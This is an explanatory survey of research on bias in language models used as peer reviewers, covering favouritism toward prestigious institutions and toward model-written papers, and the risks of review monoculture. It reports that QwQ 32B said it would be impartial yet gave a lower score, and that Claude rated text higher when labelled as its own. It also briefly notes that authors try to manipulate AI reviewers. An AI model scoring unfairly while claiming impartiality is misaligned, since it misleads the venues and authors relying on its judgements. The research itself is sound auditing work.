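An author's record affected scores more often than the author's university did. In over 40% of cases, GPT-4o Mini, QwQ 32B and Mistral Small each gave a higher score to an author with 100 publications at top venues than to one with none, and the reverse was rare. Nearly all the models also favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate. Gemini tended to favour men, while GPT-4o Mini and Mistral Small tended to favour women. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that developers sometimes overcorrect when they try to train social bias out of their models.

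Some reviews openly mentioned the author's university. Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". QwQ 32B wrote that it did not recognise Dong A University in Vietnam as a top institution, but that this "shouldn't bias the review". It gave the paper a 6, and gave the same paper a 7 when the author came from MIT. A model can evidently state that it should be impartial and still give a lower score, so telling it to ignore the author may not help much.

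The audit does not fully separate the effect of a university's rank from that of its country. The invented authors had names typical of their university's country, and four of the lower-ranked universities were in Vietnam, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Nigeria, which had no university in the higher-ranked group. Rank probably matters apart from country, since both DeepSeek models tested placed Savannah State last of all sixteen, even though its invented authors had American names. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments designed to separate the two effects in models that evaluate candidates. The experiments also varied the prestige of the journal in which a candidate had published, and journal prestige was the strongest signal. This fits the large effect of publication records in the ICLR audit.

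### Preferences that the final score hides

Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured each model's scores in two ways. The hard rating is the model's most probable score. The soft rating is the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each. In the invented example below, a model reviews the same paper under two affiliations.

| Affiliation | Chance of a 5 | Chance of a 6 | Chance of a 7 | Hard rating | Soft rating |
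|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked university | 5% | 55% | 40% | 6 | 6.35 |
| Lower-ranked university | 15% | 70% | 15% | 6 | 6.00 |

The soft rating in the first row is 5 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.55 + 7 × 0.40 = 6.35. The hard ratings show no difference between the universities, but chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, according to these probabilities. Over many reviews, the paper would receive a 7 in 40% of cases with the first affiliation and in 15% with the second.

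Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, shows the same pattern. On accepted papers, its hard rating favoured the higher-ranked university in 4.3% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 1.5%; the rest were ties. Its soft rating favoured the higher-ranked university in 68.6% and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%.

The second pair of figures shows only how often one soft rating was higher, not by how much. Macharla Vasu and colleagues rounded soft ratings to two decimal places, so 6.01 against 6.00 counts as a win. The preference was widespread, but it may have been tiny in most cases. The researchers suggest that training has taught the models to appear neutral without removing the underlying preference. A simpler explanation is that whole-number scores hide small preferences, whatever the judge's training. In either case, a venue that checks only final scores can miss a bias that would affect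 some authors once the model has reviewed thousands of papers.

### Which effects survive statistical correction

Howell and colleagues studied only GPT-4o-mini, but in much greater depth. They took ten recent PNAS articles from the physical, biological and social sciences and attached 40 invented names that signalled different genders and ethnicities. They assigned each invented author to Harvard, Stanford or a much less prestigious public university in Massachusetts or California. This keeps the prestige comparison within one country and largely within one region.

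The model answered five separate questions about each paper. Acting as an editor, it gave a quality score from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject the paper without review. Acting as a reviewer, it gave another quality score, wrote comments and recommended whether to reject. Howell and colleagues repeated every combination of author, institution and paper 50 times. Including the anonymous versions, this produced 402,500 responses.

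With this much data, researchers can test many possible effects, and some will look real by chance. If none of 40 possible effects exists and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Howell and colleagues therefore applied the Holm correction to the tests that broke the results down by field or by combinations of traits. This correction requires the strongest of 40 results to pass a threshold 40 times stricter than usual, the next strongest to pass one 39 times stricter, and so on. The table shows the results for the main findings.

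| Finding | Size | Robust to correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower editor scores for low-prestige institutions | 0.5% to 1.7%, depending on the field | Yes, in all three fields |
| Lower reviewer scores for low-prestige institutions | 0.5% in physical and 1.1% in biological sciences | Only in physical sciences |
| More rejection recommendations for low-prestige institutions | 0.5 percentage points | No |
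| Women do worse relative to men at low-prestige than at high-prestige institutions | 0.6% in reviewer scores, 1.6 points in rejection recommendations | Yes |
| More rejection recommendations for Black authors at high-prestige institutions | 1.2 percentage points | No |

At the less prestigious universities, women received slightly lower reviewer scores and more rejection recommendations than men, while at Harvard and Stanford the pattern was reversed. Neither gap was statistically reliable on its own, but the difference between the two gaps was. Comparing all women with all men, or comparing institutions without regard to gender, would have missed this disadvantage.

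In general, the reviewer also recommended rejection less often when the paper carried a name, by 1.7 percentage points compared with an average rejection rate of 6.7%. The size of this effect is less certain because there were only 500 anonymous responses per question, against 80,000 with names. The result still suggests that a venue should not mix anonymous and named papers in the same pool.

The penalties for low prestige are small, typically less than one point on a 100-point scale. But PNAS had already published all ten papers, so few were near rejection. Howell and colleagues expect the author's identity to matter more for borderline papers, where a small change in score can change the decision, but they cannot confirm this with their data.

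To look for a possible cause, they also asked a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, to invent 8,000 CVs for the same authors. It gave authors at prestigious universities more publications and citations, and gave them tenure far more often, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. It gave tenure to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women, while the actual American figures are 53.7% and 40.8%. The models have apparently learned an exaggerated picture of academic careers from their training data. However, a different model scored the papers, so the CVs only suggest an explanation.

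### Economists, invented CVs and famous names

Audits in other fields have found similar results. For *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) collected 8,910 evaluations of economics papers from four models, varying the author's gender, institution and prominence. GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 rated papers significantly higher when they carried the name of a top male economist than when they were anonymous. These three models also favoured elite institutions. The paper's introduction includes the fourth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the finding about institutions, but its abstract does not.

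Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, used abstracts from five fields instead of full papers. In two experiments they added an invented CV for the author, either impressive or unimpressive. In a third they attached the name of a famous researcher. All these changes shifted the scores of the four models they tested. The author information affected the smaller models' scores less than the larger models', possibly because larger models contain more information about who is famous. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that more capable models will be more impartial.

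### Why some studies find no effect

Alharbi, by contrast, found that author details made little difference to the scores two models gave or to the share of planted errors they found. The models received 165 ICLR 2026 submissions with no author details, with highly ranked institutions, or with low-prestige ones. Qwen2.5-VL's average score was 7.44 with prestigious institutions and 7.38 with low-prestige ones, and Pixtral-Large's averages were 7.13 and 7.08.

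This audit could have missed a bias. The two models gave nearly the same scores to strong and weak papers, so a university's name was unlikely to move those scores much. Alharbi also invented the low-prestige institutions, so the models could not have learned to associate them with weaker research, as they may have with real universities.

The results may not conflict. Alharbi's gaps between prestigious and low-prestige institutions are 0.8% and 0.7% of the score, about the same as the penalties that Howell and colleagues found. A difference that small is hard to tell from chance in a study of roughly 10,000 reviews, but easier to detect in one with 402,500 responses.

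In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that affiliation had almost no effect. They asked five models to guess which quarter of the journal rankings each of 200 published papers came from, showing each paper with no affiliation, with a prestigious one and with a less prestigious one. No model showed a statistically significant bias towards prestigious affiliations.

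The detailed counts are less reassuring. All five models ranked more papers in the top half when the affiliation was prestigious than when it was not. The differences were only two, two, three, four and ten papers out of 200, and each could be due to chance, but all five are in the same direction that other audits found.

The task was also a poor test of bias. The best model guessed the right quarter only 35% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and the models put most papers in the middle two quarters. The list of less prestigious affiliations ended with the Walter Reed Army Institute, a well-known American military research centre that a model might not treat as obscure.

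Together, these studies indicate that many of the older models have a real but modest bias toward prestige. They don't give a single figure for its size because they differ in the models and institutions they tested and in how they measured bias. An audit that finds no bias is most convincing when the same model can tell good papers from bad ones. If it can't, the result may only mean that the model's judgments don't respond to any difference between papers.

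### Do newer models have the same bias?

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three models from late 2026 (Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon) to rate the writing quality of four unpublished texts from 0 to 10. Popov changed only the filename between versions, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Chen". Each model rated each version 152 times, for a total of 10,944 ratings.

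The filename affected the scores all three models gave, typically by 0.1 to 0.2 points. On average, Claude and Gemini scored a text about 0.05 points lower when it came from "Chen" than when it came from "Sergey", while GPT-6.1 Sol showed no measurable difference. The effects on individual texts were much larger and went in both directions. Gemini rated a short exam answer 0.24 points higher when it came from Chen, but an extract from a book 0.35 points lower.

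If an audit finds an average change in score close to zero, the author's name may make no difference, or it may help some papers and hurt others. An author whose paper loses half a point gains nothing when another author's paper gains half a point. Audits should therefore report how much each paper's score changes as well as the average across papers.

The effect of naming an author also depended on how the model received the text. When Popov included the exam answer and its filename in the written request, Claude gave it 0.69 points more if the filename named Claude as the author. When the model opened an uploaded file instead, the same label lowered the score by 0.28 points. A venue can't rely on somebody else's audit of the same model if its own software passes papers to the model differently.

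Popov's experiment shows that current models still respond to irrelevant information about authorship. It used general writing rather than research papers and did not vary institutions, so it does not show that models favour famous universities.

### How human reviewers compare

Human reviewers can be strongly influenced by a famous name. In a 2022 experiment described by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, Huber and colleagues invited 3,300 people to review a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the junior researcher's name, 65.4% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 22.6% of those who saw the laureate's name.

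No audit of language models described above found an effect nearly as large. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5 judged 30 abstracts under different affiliations. Its acceptance rates differed by 1.7 percentage points between higher- and lower-tier institutions, compared with 12.5 points for human reviewers in earlier research.

These comparisons favour the models, but they are rough. A Nobel laureate is an extreme case, and the human and model figures come from different papers. Howell and colleagues say their study can't show whether GPT-4o-mini is more or less biased than people, because no human reviewers assessed the same manuscripts. The human baseline for gender bias is also disputed. Howell and colleagues cite an analysis of 145 journals that found no systematic disadvantage for women in reviewers' ratings or editors' decisions.

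The effect of using a model on identity bias also depends on how a venue reviews papers now. A single-blind journal might reduce the bias by replacing its reviewers with a model, particularly if it removed the authors' names first. If a double-blind conference gave a model papers with names on them, it would introduce a bias it had tried to prevent.

### Could an author's institution be legitimate evidence?

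Some people would defend a preference for prestigious institutions as a reasonable use of information. A reader can't tell from a paper whether the authors carried out an experiment as carefully as they claim, and a well-equipped laboratory may be more likely to have done so. Pataranutaporn and colleagues mention a 1994 study in which journals were more likely to accept papers by authors affiliated with their editors. Those papers also attracted more citations, so the editors may have been recognising better work.

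Howell and colleagues reply that the papers in their audit were identical, so the institution was unrelated to the quality of the work. This does not fully answer the defence, because the model could not detect that the papers were identical, and among ordinary submissions an author's institution might be correlated with qualities that aren't evident from the text.

A venue offers its authors a judgement of their paper. A researcher at a little-known university can fix a weak experiment but can't change the average quality of the university's work. Marking the paper down for that average holds the researcher responsible for other people's research. It also helps keep well-known universities ahead, because publications bring the jobs and grants that make the next paper easier to write. Citations can't show whether the lower mark is deserved, since researchers may cite a paper partly because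 its authors are well known.

If a venue thinks a laboratory's record is relevant, it can say so and ask for specific evidence, such as the original data. A model that lowers a score because of a university's name applies a criterion the venue never announced, and often doesn't mention it in the review.

### Does hiding the authors' names solve the problem?

Howell and colleagues recommend removing names and institutions before the model sees the paper, and evidence from human review gives this some support. When the *American Economic Review* experimented with double-blind review, outcomes improved modestly for women and for authors from lower-ranked institutions, according to Pataranutaporn and colleagues' summary. In their own study, models could still distinguish papers in higher-ranked journals from those in lower-ranked ones after they removed the authors' details, so anonymity need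 not make the scores useless.

Anonymity is in one respect easier to enforce with a model than with a person, because a human reviewer can search for the title online, whereas a model without web access has only what the venue gives it. Software can also remove filenames and other hidden information, as Popov recommends. Howell and colleagues consider this more reliable than instructing a model to be fair, since other studies have found that such instructions produce superficial or unstable improvements.

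A model may recognise a paper without seeing any names. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten PNAS papers, although it had no internet access and the journal had published them after the model's training data ended. The titles and authors were already in that data from earlier drafts and press coverage. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify any authors.

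A venue can hardly rewrite submissions in this way, because it would be judging a different text. Alharbi removed the acknowledgements and the reference list, since authors often cite their own work. That protects anonymity better, but a model without the references can't check whether the authors have credited earlier research. A system that searches the web for related work, as the one at AAAI-26 did, could also find a public draft that names the authors.

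Models can sometimes infer who wrote a paper, even one they were not trained on. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave two models the titles and abstracts of papers published after their training, with five possible authors for each. The better model, Qwen2.5-72B, ranked the true author first 42% of the time when the four wrong candidates worked on similar topics, about twice the 20% expected from guessing. This rose to 69% when the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields. The models did about equally well with junior and senior authors, so fame does not explain the result. Gloire and Mitra attribute it to the way researchers choose and frame their problems.

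They also report that human researchers identified the right author only 11% of the time, and describe the models as nearly four times better. This exaggerates the difference, because the humans did worse than guessing, and their score comes from 20 graduate researchers who judged five papers each. Comparing the models with chance is more informative.

The experiment also made the task easier than it would be in a real review, because it gave the models a list of five candidates. When Gloire and Mitra asked models to name authors without a list, the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. But the two models they tested are old by current standards, and newer ones may do better.

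A model that can name a paper's author when asked might still ignore that knowledge when it reviews the paper. Neither Howell and colleagues nor Gloire and Mitra tested whether recognising an author affects the score. A venue could test this by having the model score old anonymous submissions twice, once as written and once reworded to make their authors unrecognisable. If rewording lowered the scores of well-known authors more than those of unknown ones, removing the names would not have been enough to keep identity from affecting the scores.

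## What kinds of papers lose when one model judges them all?

Even when a venue hides the authors' names, models respond to features of the text that have little to do with the research. In experiments, they have favoured papers written by models and confident wording, and have marked down human-written papers about risks and biases. Human reviewers have preferences too, but these vary, so an author who meets an unsympathetic reviewer may find a better one at the next venue. If every venue uses the same model, the author faces the same preferences at each one.

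### Do models prefer papers written by models?

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference with 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten machine learning topics and 100 papers that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. The system that wrote these papers predicted its experimental results because running the experiments would have taken too long. A DeepSeek model then reviewed all the papers, acting as three reviewers and an area chair.

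When the two papers in a pair had the same keywords, the model-written one scored higher in 66% of cases and the human-written one in 26%. The simulated conference accepted 78 of the model-written papers and 49 of the human-written ones, so most of the papers it accepted reported experiments that nobody had run.

Human annotators then judged 15 of the pairs. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the model-written one in 33.3%. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, and Li and colleagues chose those with the largest differences in score, so they probably show more disagreement between the model and people than typical pairs would. The result does not depend on DeepSeek favouring its own prose, since GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 also favoured the model-written papers.

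More recent models show the same preference. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) compared research proposals by human experts with proposals by several models. Human reviewers gave both kinds about 3.5 on average. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written proposals 4.47 and the human-written ones 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47.

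The two AI reviewers agreed closely with people about the human-written proposals but disagreed with them about the AI-written ones. AI-written proposals had an especially large lead in clarity and structure, where they scored close to the top mark of 5 and human-written ones scored about 3.75. Neither reviewer favoured its own company's model, and both gave their highest scores to proposals written by ChatGPT. A venue therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing a reviewer from a different company than the one whose model the authors used.

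### AI-assisted papers at real conferences

Few authors hand a whole paper to a model, but many use one for part of the writing. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined whether AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers, using more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. The study counted a text as AI-assisted if its wording suggested that a model had produced more than 15% of it. The table gives the average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025.

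| | Other reviews | AI-assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards both groups of papers, but 0.38 points more lenient towards the AI-assisted ones. This difference isn't reliable evidence of favouritism, because the four averages come from different papers.

Sharma and colleagues therefore compared human and AI-assisted reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had at least one of each. The AI-assisted reviews' extra generosity toward AI-assisted papers fell to 0.10 points, which was not statistically significant. They then sorted the papers by quality, using the score from one randomly chosen human review that they left out of the comparison. AI-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points more generous than human reviews to the weakest papers, but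 hardly more generous to good ones. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and only 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited more often from a leniency that applied to all weak papers.

The comparison of reviews of the same paper showed no significant favouritism toward AI-assisted papers within any quality group. Each group contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. A separate regression found favouritism of about half a point among papers of middling quality. The evidence counts against a large general preference for AI-assisted papers, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one near the threshold for acceptance.

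Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers with no human involvement, and it gave almost all of them scores between 6 and 7. This rating compression hurts strong papers, because their scores hardly differ from those of weak ones.

These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. At the real conferences, people had usually done the research, and reviewers who used models could overrule them. In the simulation, a model wrote whole papers and no person checked the reviews, so the simulation is closer to unsupervised judgement.

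### Wording and second-language English

In Baumann and colleagues' experiments on 60 ICLR 2026 papers, automatic rewording without new results raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, enough to move a borderline paper across an acceptance threshold. Li and colleagues found a smaller rise, from 5.69 to 5.94, when a model polished human-written papers without changing their content. Some authors also try to manipulate AI reviewers directly, which most conferences forbid.

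Some rewording makes a paper clearer, and a reader may fairly reward that. But Baumann and colleagues found that some of the more substantial changes added interpretations that the experiments did not support. The rewritten papers also became more alike: the average similarity between their opening sections rose from 0.497 to 0.529. If venues reward this style, authors who prefer to write in their own way will be at a disadvantage.

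The team that audited nine models for identity bias has since tested two features of style separately. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers in four ways while keeping the content the same. Two versions differed in confidence. A task that "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version "appears challenging" in the cautious one. The other two imitated the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native and non-native writers of English. Six models then reviewed the papers.

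Confident wording had a strong and consistent advantage across the models. But the cautious versions were further from ordinary academic prose than the confident ones. The original papers contained 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones. The experiment may therefore show a penalty for heavy hedging more than a reward for confidence. Either way, researchers who are open about their uncertainty would lose to those who overstate their findings.

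The difference between native and non-native style was much smaller and varied from model to model. This is fairly reassuring for authors who write in a second language, but all the rewritten papers were grammatical, so the experiment does not show how models treat real mistakes in English. Human reviewers are not neutral either. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite several studies in which language proficiency influenced them. Cheap automatic polishing may help second-language authors at first, but it gives them less of an advantage once everybody uses it.

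### Critical, original and long papers

In the simulation by Li and colleagues, authors could revise and resubmit rejected papers. Every model-written paper had passed by the third round, but 5% of the human-written ones were still failing after five revisions. Human reviewers at ICLR had given these papers middling scores and accepted one of them. The low-scoring human-written papers often dealt with bias, risk, adversarial attacks or limitations, and papers with more negative keywords in their abstracts tended to score lower.

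Among model-written papers, scores rose with the number of such words. Li and colleagues suggest that the models were reacting to how authors framed a problem rather than to the topic, since the model-written papers described even risks in a positive tone. This is a correlation in a small sample, but if it holds more widely, a venue that relied on a model would tend to reject papers reporting that something does not work.

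Models may also put original work at a disadvantage, but human reviewers are no better. Akella and colleagues compared review scores with a disruption index, which is high when later researchers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. Both people and models tended to give lower scores to more disruptive papers.

Akella and colleagues also tested whether scores could predict which papers later became some of the most cited in their field. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen paper from this group above a randomly chosen paper outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Human reviewers reached 0.573, one model 0.600 and another 0.526. This is not good evidence that the better model has an advantage over human reviewers, because the sample deliberately included papers the reviewers had misjudged, which lowers their figure.

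Models can judge novelty better when they have to look for earlier work. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts a paper's claims, retrieves related papers and compares the two. On 182 ICLR 2025 submissions, its conclusions about novelty agreed with human reviewers' conclusions 75.3% of the time. A reviewer who just asks a chatbot for a review may get no such comparison. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) cites research in which AI-assisted ICLR reviews mentioned originality less often than other reviews. When a review overlooks originality, an original but rough paper gets less credit for its main strength.

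A model could also help some authors whom human reviewers treat badly. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) found that experts' low scores were harder to predict than their high ones. It offers one possible explanation: the models treated every topic as interesting and important, whereas people in an academic field often share a view of which topics matter. If this is right, a sound paper on an unfashionable subject might do better with a model.

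The evidence on length is limited. Earlier research had found that models favour longer answers, but the model-written papers in Li and colleagues' simulation were shorter than the human-written ones and scored higher. The two groups also differed in many other ways, so length may not have affected the scores. Gusev also cites a finding that more than half of the weaknesses AI reviewers list come from a paper's appendix. Authors who document their work thoroughly may therefore give a model more to criticise.

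### How similar are AI reviews of the same paper?

Venues ask several people to review a paper because different readers notice different problems. To see whether AI reviewers do too, Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, then calculated how close each pair of reviews was. Their measure is the average over all pairs of reviews of the same paper. A paper with *m* reviews has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so four reviews give six pairs:

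average similarity = sum of the similarities of all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Identical reviews would score 1. Human reviews of the 60 papers averaged 0.811 and AI reviews 0.882.

Baumann and colleagues produced these AI reviews themselves, with two models and one set of instructions, which probably made them more alike than reviews from many people using different chatbots. The gap was much smaller in real ICLR 2026 reviews, where the average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. Stock phrases account for part of the similarity. In the reviews the team generated with Claude, "how does the method handle" appeared for 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the ICLR reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

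Two reviews can use similar language and still make different points, so Gusev measured whether reviewers raise the same problems. A model listed the problems in each review and matched those that appeared in both. Gusev then divided the number of shared problems by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises five problems, another raises eight and they have one in common, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%.

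At ICLR, the average overlap between pairs of reviews rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 one. Pairs in which a detector flagged both reviews as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar phrasing explains little of this, because rewriting older human reviews with a model raised their overlap by less than one point. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, so detectable AI text does not explain the whole increase.

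The practical loss so far is modest. Three reviews of a paper raised an average of 19.9 different problems in 2026 and 19.0 in 2027. The third reviewer added an average of 6.12 new problems in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027.

### When every venue makes the same mistake

Similar judgements across venues do more harm when authors depend on a second chance. Suppose each judge wrongly rejects 20% of good papers, and an author submits a good paper to three venues in turn. If the judges are independent, the chance that all three reject it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three venues use the same model, and it always gives the same answer to the same paper, the chance is 20%.

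Most real cases fall in between. Chatbots vary from run to run, authors revise their papers, and human judges are not fully independent. Suppose that 10% of good papers have a feature that leads every judge to reject them, and that each judge independently rejects 11.1% of the rest. Each judge still rejects 20% of good papers overall.

| Judges at the three venues | Good papers rejected by the first | Good papers rejected by all three |
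|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 0.8% |
| Partly alike | 20% | 10.1% |
| One deterministic model | 20% | 20% |

A test of accuracy at a single venue would not distinguish these cases, since the error rate is 20% in all of them.

The same arithmetic is also an argument for uniformity, because independent judges give bad papers more chances. If each judge wrongly accepts 20% of bad papers, an author who tries three independent venues gets a bad paper published 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the time. If all three venues use the same deterministic model, the figure stays at 20%.

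### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using models from different companies would give venues less independent judgments than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that models may become less independent as they improve.

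*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in perfect step. These figures exaggerate the models' shared faults, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

In peer review, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. The models evidently agreed on something other than what the human reviewers valued. Nothing in the data suggests that the models were right and the people wrong, though this is possible in principle.

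Hiring simulations show how such agreement could affect individuals. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If the firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead chose the top quarter as ranked by a randomly selected model, about 20% got none.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. Post-training raised the share of applicants whom the models collectively rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. It also made the models better at matching applicants' skills to the job and less likely to choose older applicants.

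An applicant whom every model rejects may be a weak candidate, so these percentages are not rates of wrongful exclusion. Bone and colleagues' findings also suggest that training that improves a model's judgement can spread a new bias to most models at once. An editor who saw only the improved accuracy would have no reason to look for the bias.

### Can a more accurate model make decisions worse?

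Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is better than the people it replaces.

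In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately. In some cases, each firm does best by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The proof assumes two things. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, either ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second does better if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

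For example, suppose two venues each take one paper from a pool of three, two good and one flawed. Each venue's own reviewers rank the flawed paper first 10% of the time and second 30%. The shared model is more accurate, ranking it first 5% of the time and second 28%.

If both venues use the model, they accept its top two papers, and the flawed paper gets in 5% + 28% = 33% of the time. If both use their own reviewers, the first venue accepts the flawed paper 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the second venue's reviewers choose between the flawed paper and the remaining good one. They prefer the flawed one 25% of the time, which is the 10% when they rank it first plus half of the 30% when they rank it second. The flawed paper therefore gets in 10% + 90% × 25% = 32.5% of the time, slightly less often than with the model, because the second venue's reviewers judge the remaining papers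 afresh instead of taking the model's second choice. Yet if only one venue went back to its own reviewers, it would do slightly worse than before, so neither has a reason to change.

The difference in this example is tiny, and the theorem shows only that such losses are possible. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture there poses no grave risk to overall welfare. A much more accurate shared model would also make up for the loss of independence. Lower average quality is therefore a weaker objection to a shared model than the harm to the particular authors it misjudges.

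### Is being rejected everywhere a separate wrong?

Philosophers writing about hiring and lending have argued that it is. They concede that if one employer rejects a qualified applicant for a silly reason, such as the colour of the applicant's shoelaces, the employer has made a poor choice but has not necessarily wronged anyone. Employers have no general duty to pursue their own interests efficiently, and the applicant can apply elsewhere.

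But when the same silly criterion governs most of the jobs in a field, the applicant loses access to an important part of life. An arbitrary criterion can't justify a harm of that size, because it doesn't even help the employers who use it. Even a useful criterion may not justify the harm if the exclusion is severe. The applicant can have this complaint without belonging to a disadvantaged group, so a model could pass every standard test of fairness between groups and still reject the same few people everywhere.

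The argument applies to publishing with two differences. Its opening concession is harder to make for a journal or conference, because venues tell authors which criteria they will use. An author who prepares a paper to meet those criteria has a claim to a decision based on them, even from a single venue. The second part, about exclusion from a whole field, depends on how widely venues use the same model. Few venues yet let a model decide alone, so this harm is mostly a future risk. It could arise without any venue officially adopting a model if enough reviewers at different venues consult the same few chatbots and accept the answers.

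Peng and Garg, whose work Kim, Garg and colleagues discuss, have pointed out that monoculture can benefit job applicants on average. A similar number of people find work, and those rated highly by the algorithm can choose between several offers. Authors would gain little in this way, because journals generally forbid them to submit a paper to more than one place at a time.

The philosophers propose making the errors less uniform, even if nobody can remove them. Several models may be equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. Choosing one at random for each decision would give everyone a chance without lowering average accuracy. For papers, this would work only to the extent that the models err differently. It would also restore some of the luck that lets poor papers through on a second or third attempt.

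### Human reviewers share fashions and prejudices too

Human judges are not independent either, and some of their shared biases are strong. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) used a model to search reviews from leading language technology conferences for bias based on the language a paper studied. It found such bias in 14.79% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, compared with 0.37% for papers on English. Most of it was negative. The model may have mislabelled some reviews, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference. A researcher who studies such a language may meet the same prejudice at one conference after another, even when no AI is involved.

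Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors are spread across people with different expertise and partly cancel out, while the errors of similar models add up. This is true of personal quirks, but averaging can't remove a prejudice that most reviewers hold. The disagreements between the two NeurIPS committees suggest that much human error is individual. Resubmitting a paper to new human reviewers gives most authors a real second chance, but it helps authors less if their field looks down on their subject.

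A shared model is also easier to test and correct than a community of reviewers. Auditors can test it thousands of times, and its developer can correct a fault everywhere at once, while nobody can retrain 17,000 reviewers. But auditors have to know what to look for, and they test for gender and prestige bias because people already suspect it. If a model gives lower scores to papers that organise a proof in an unusual way, the rejected authors have no obvious group in common and may never discover that their papers were rejected for the same reason.

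## How can unpublished work leak when a model reads it?

Unpublished papers are usually confidential, but many reviewers now use chat services whose standard terms may let the provider store what they upload, show it to staff and train future models on it. There is no publicly confirmed case of a manuscript reaching a rival or the public this way, though authors would rarely find out if it happened.

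### What reviewers and editors owe authors

Authors have to show their work to strangers, often competitors, before they can get credit for it. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), therefore calls manuscripts the authors' "private, confidential property". Editors must not even reveal that a journal has received a paper. Reviewers must not discuss the paper publicly, use its ideas before publication or keep a copy after the review. *Are authors' intellect and copyright safe and protected during peer review?* (Teixeira da Silva and Daly, 2026) describes submission as a social contract between authors, editors and reviewers.

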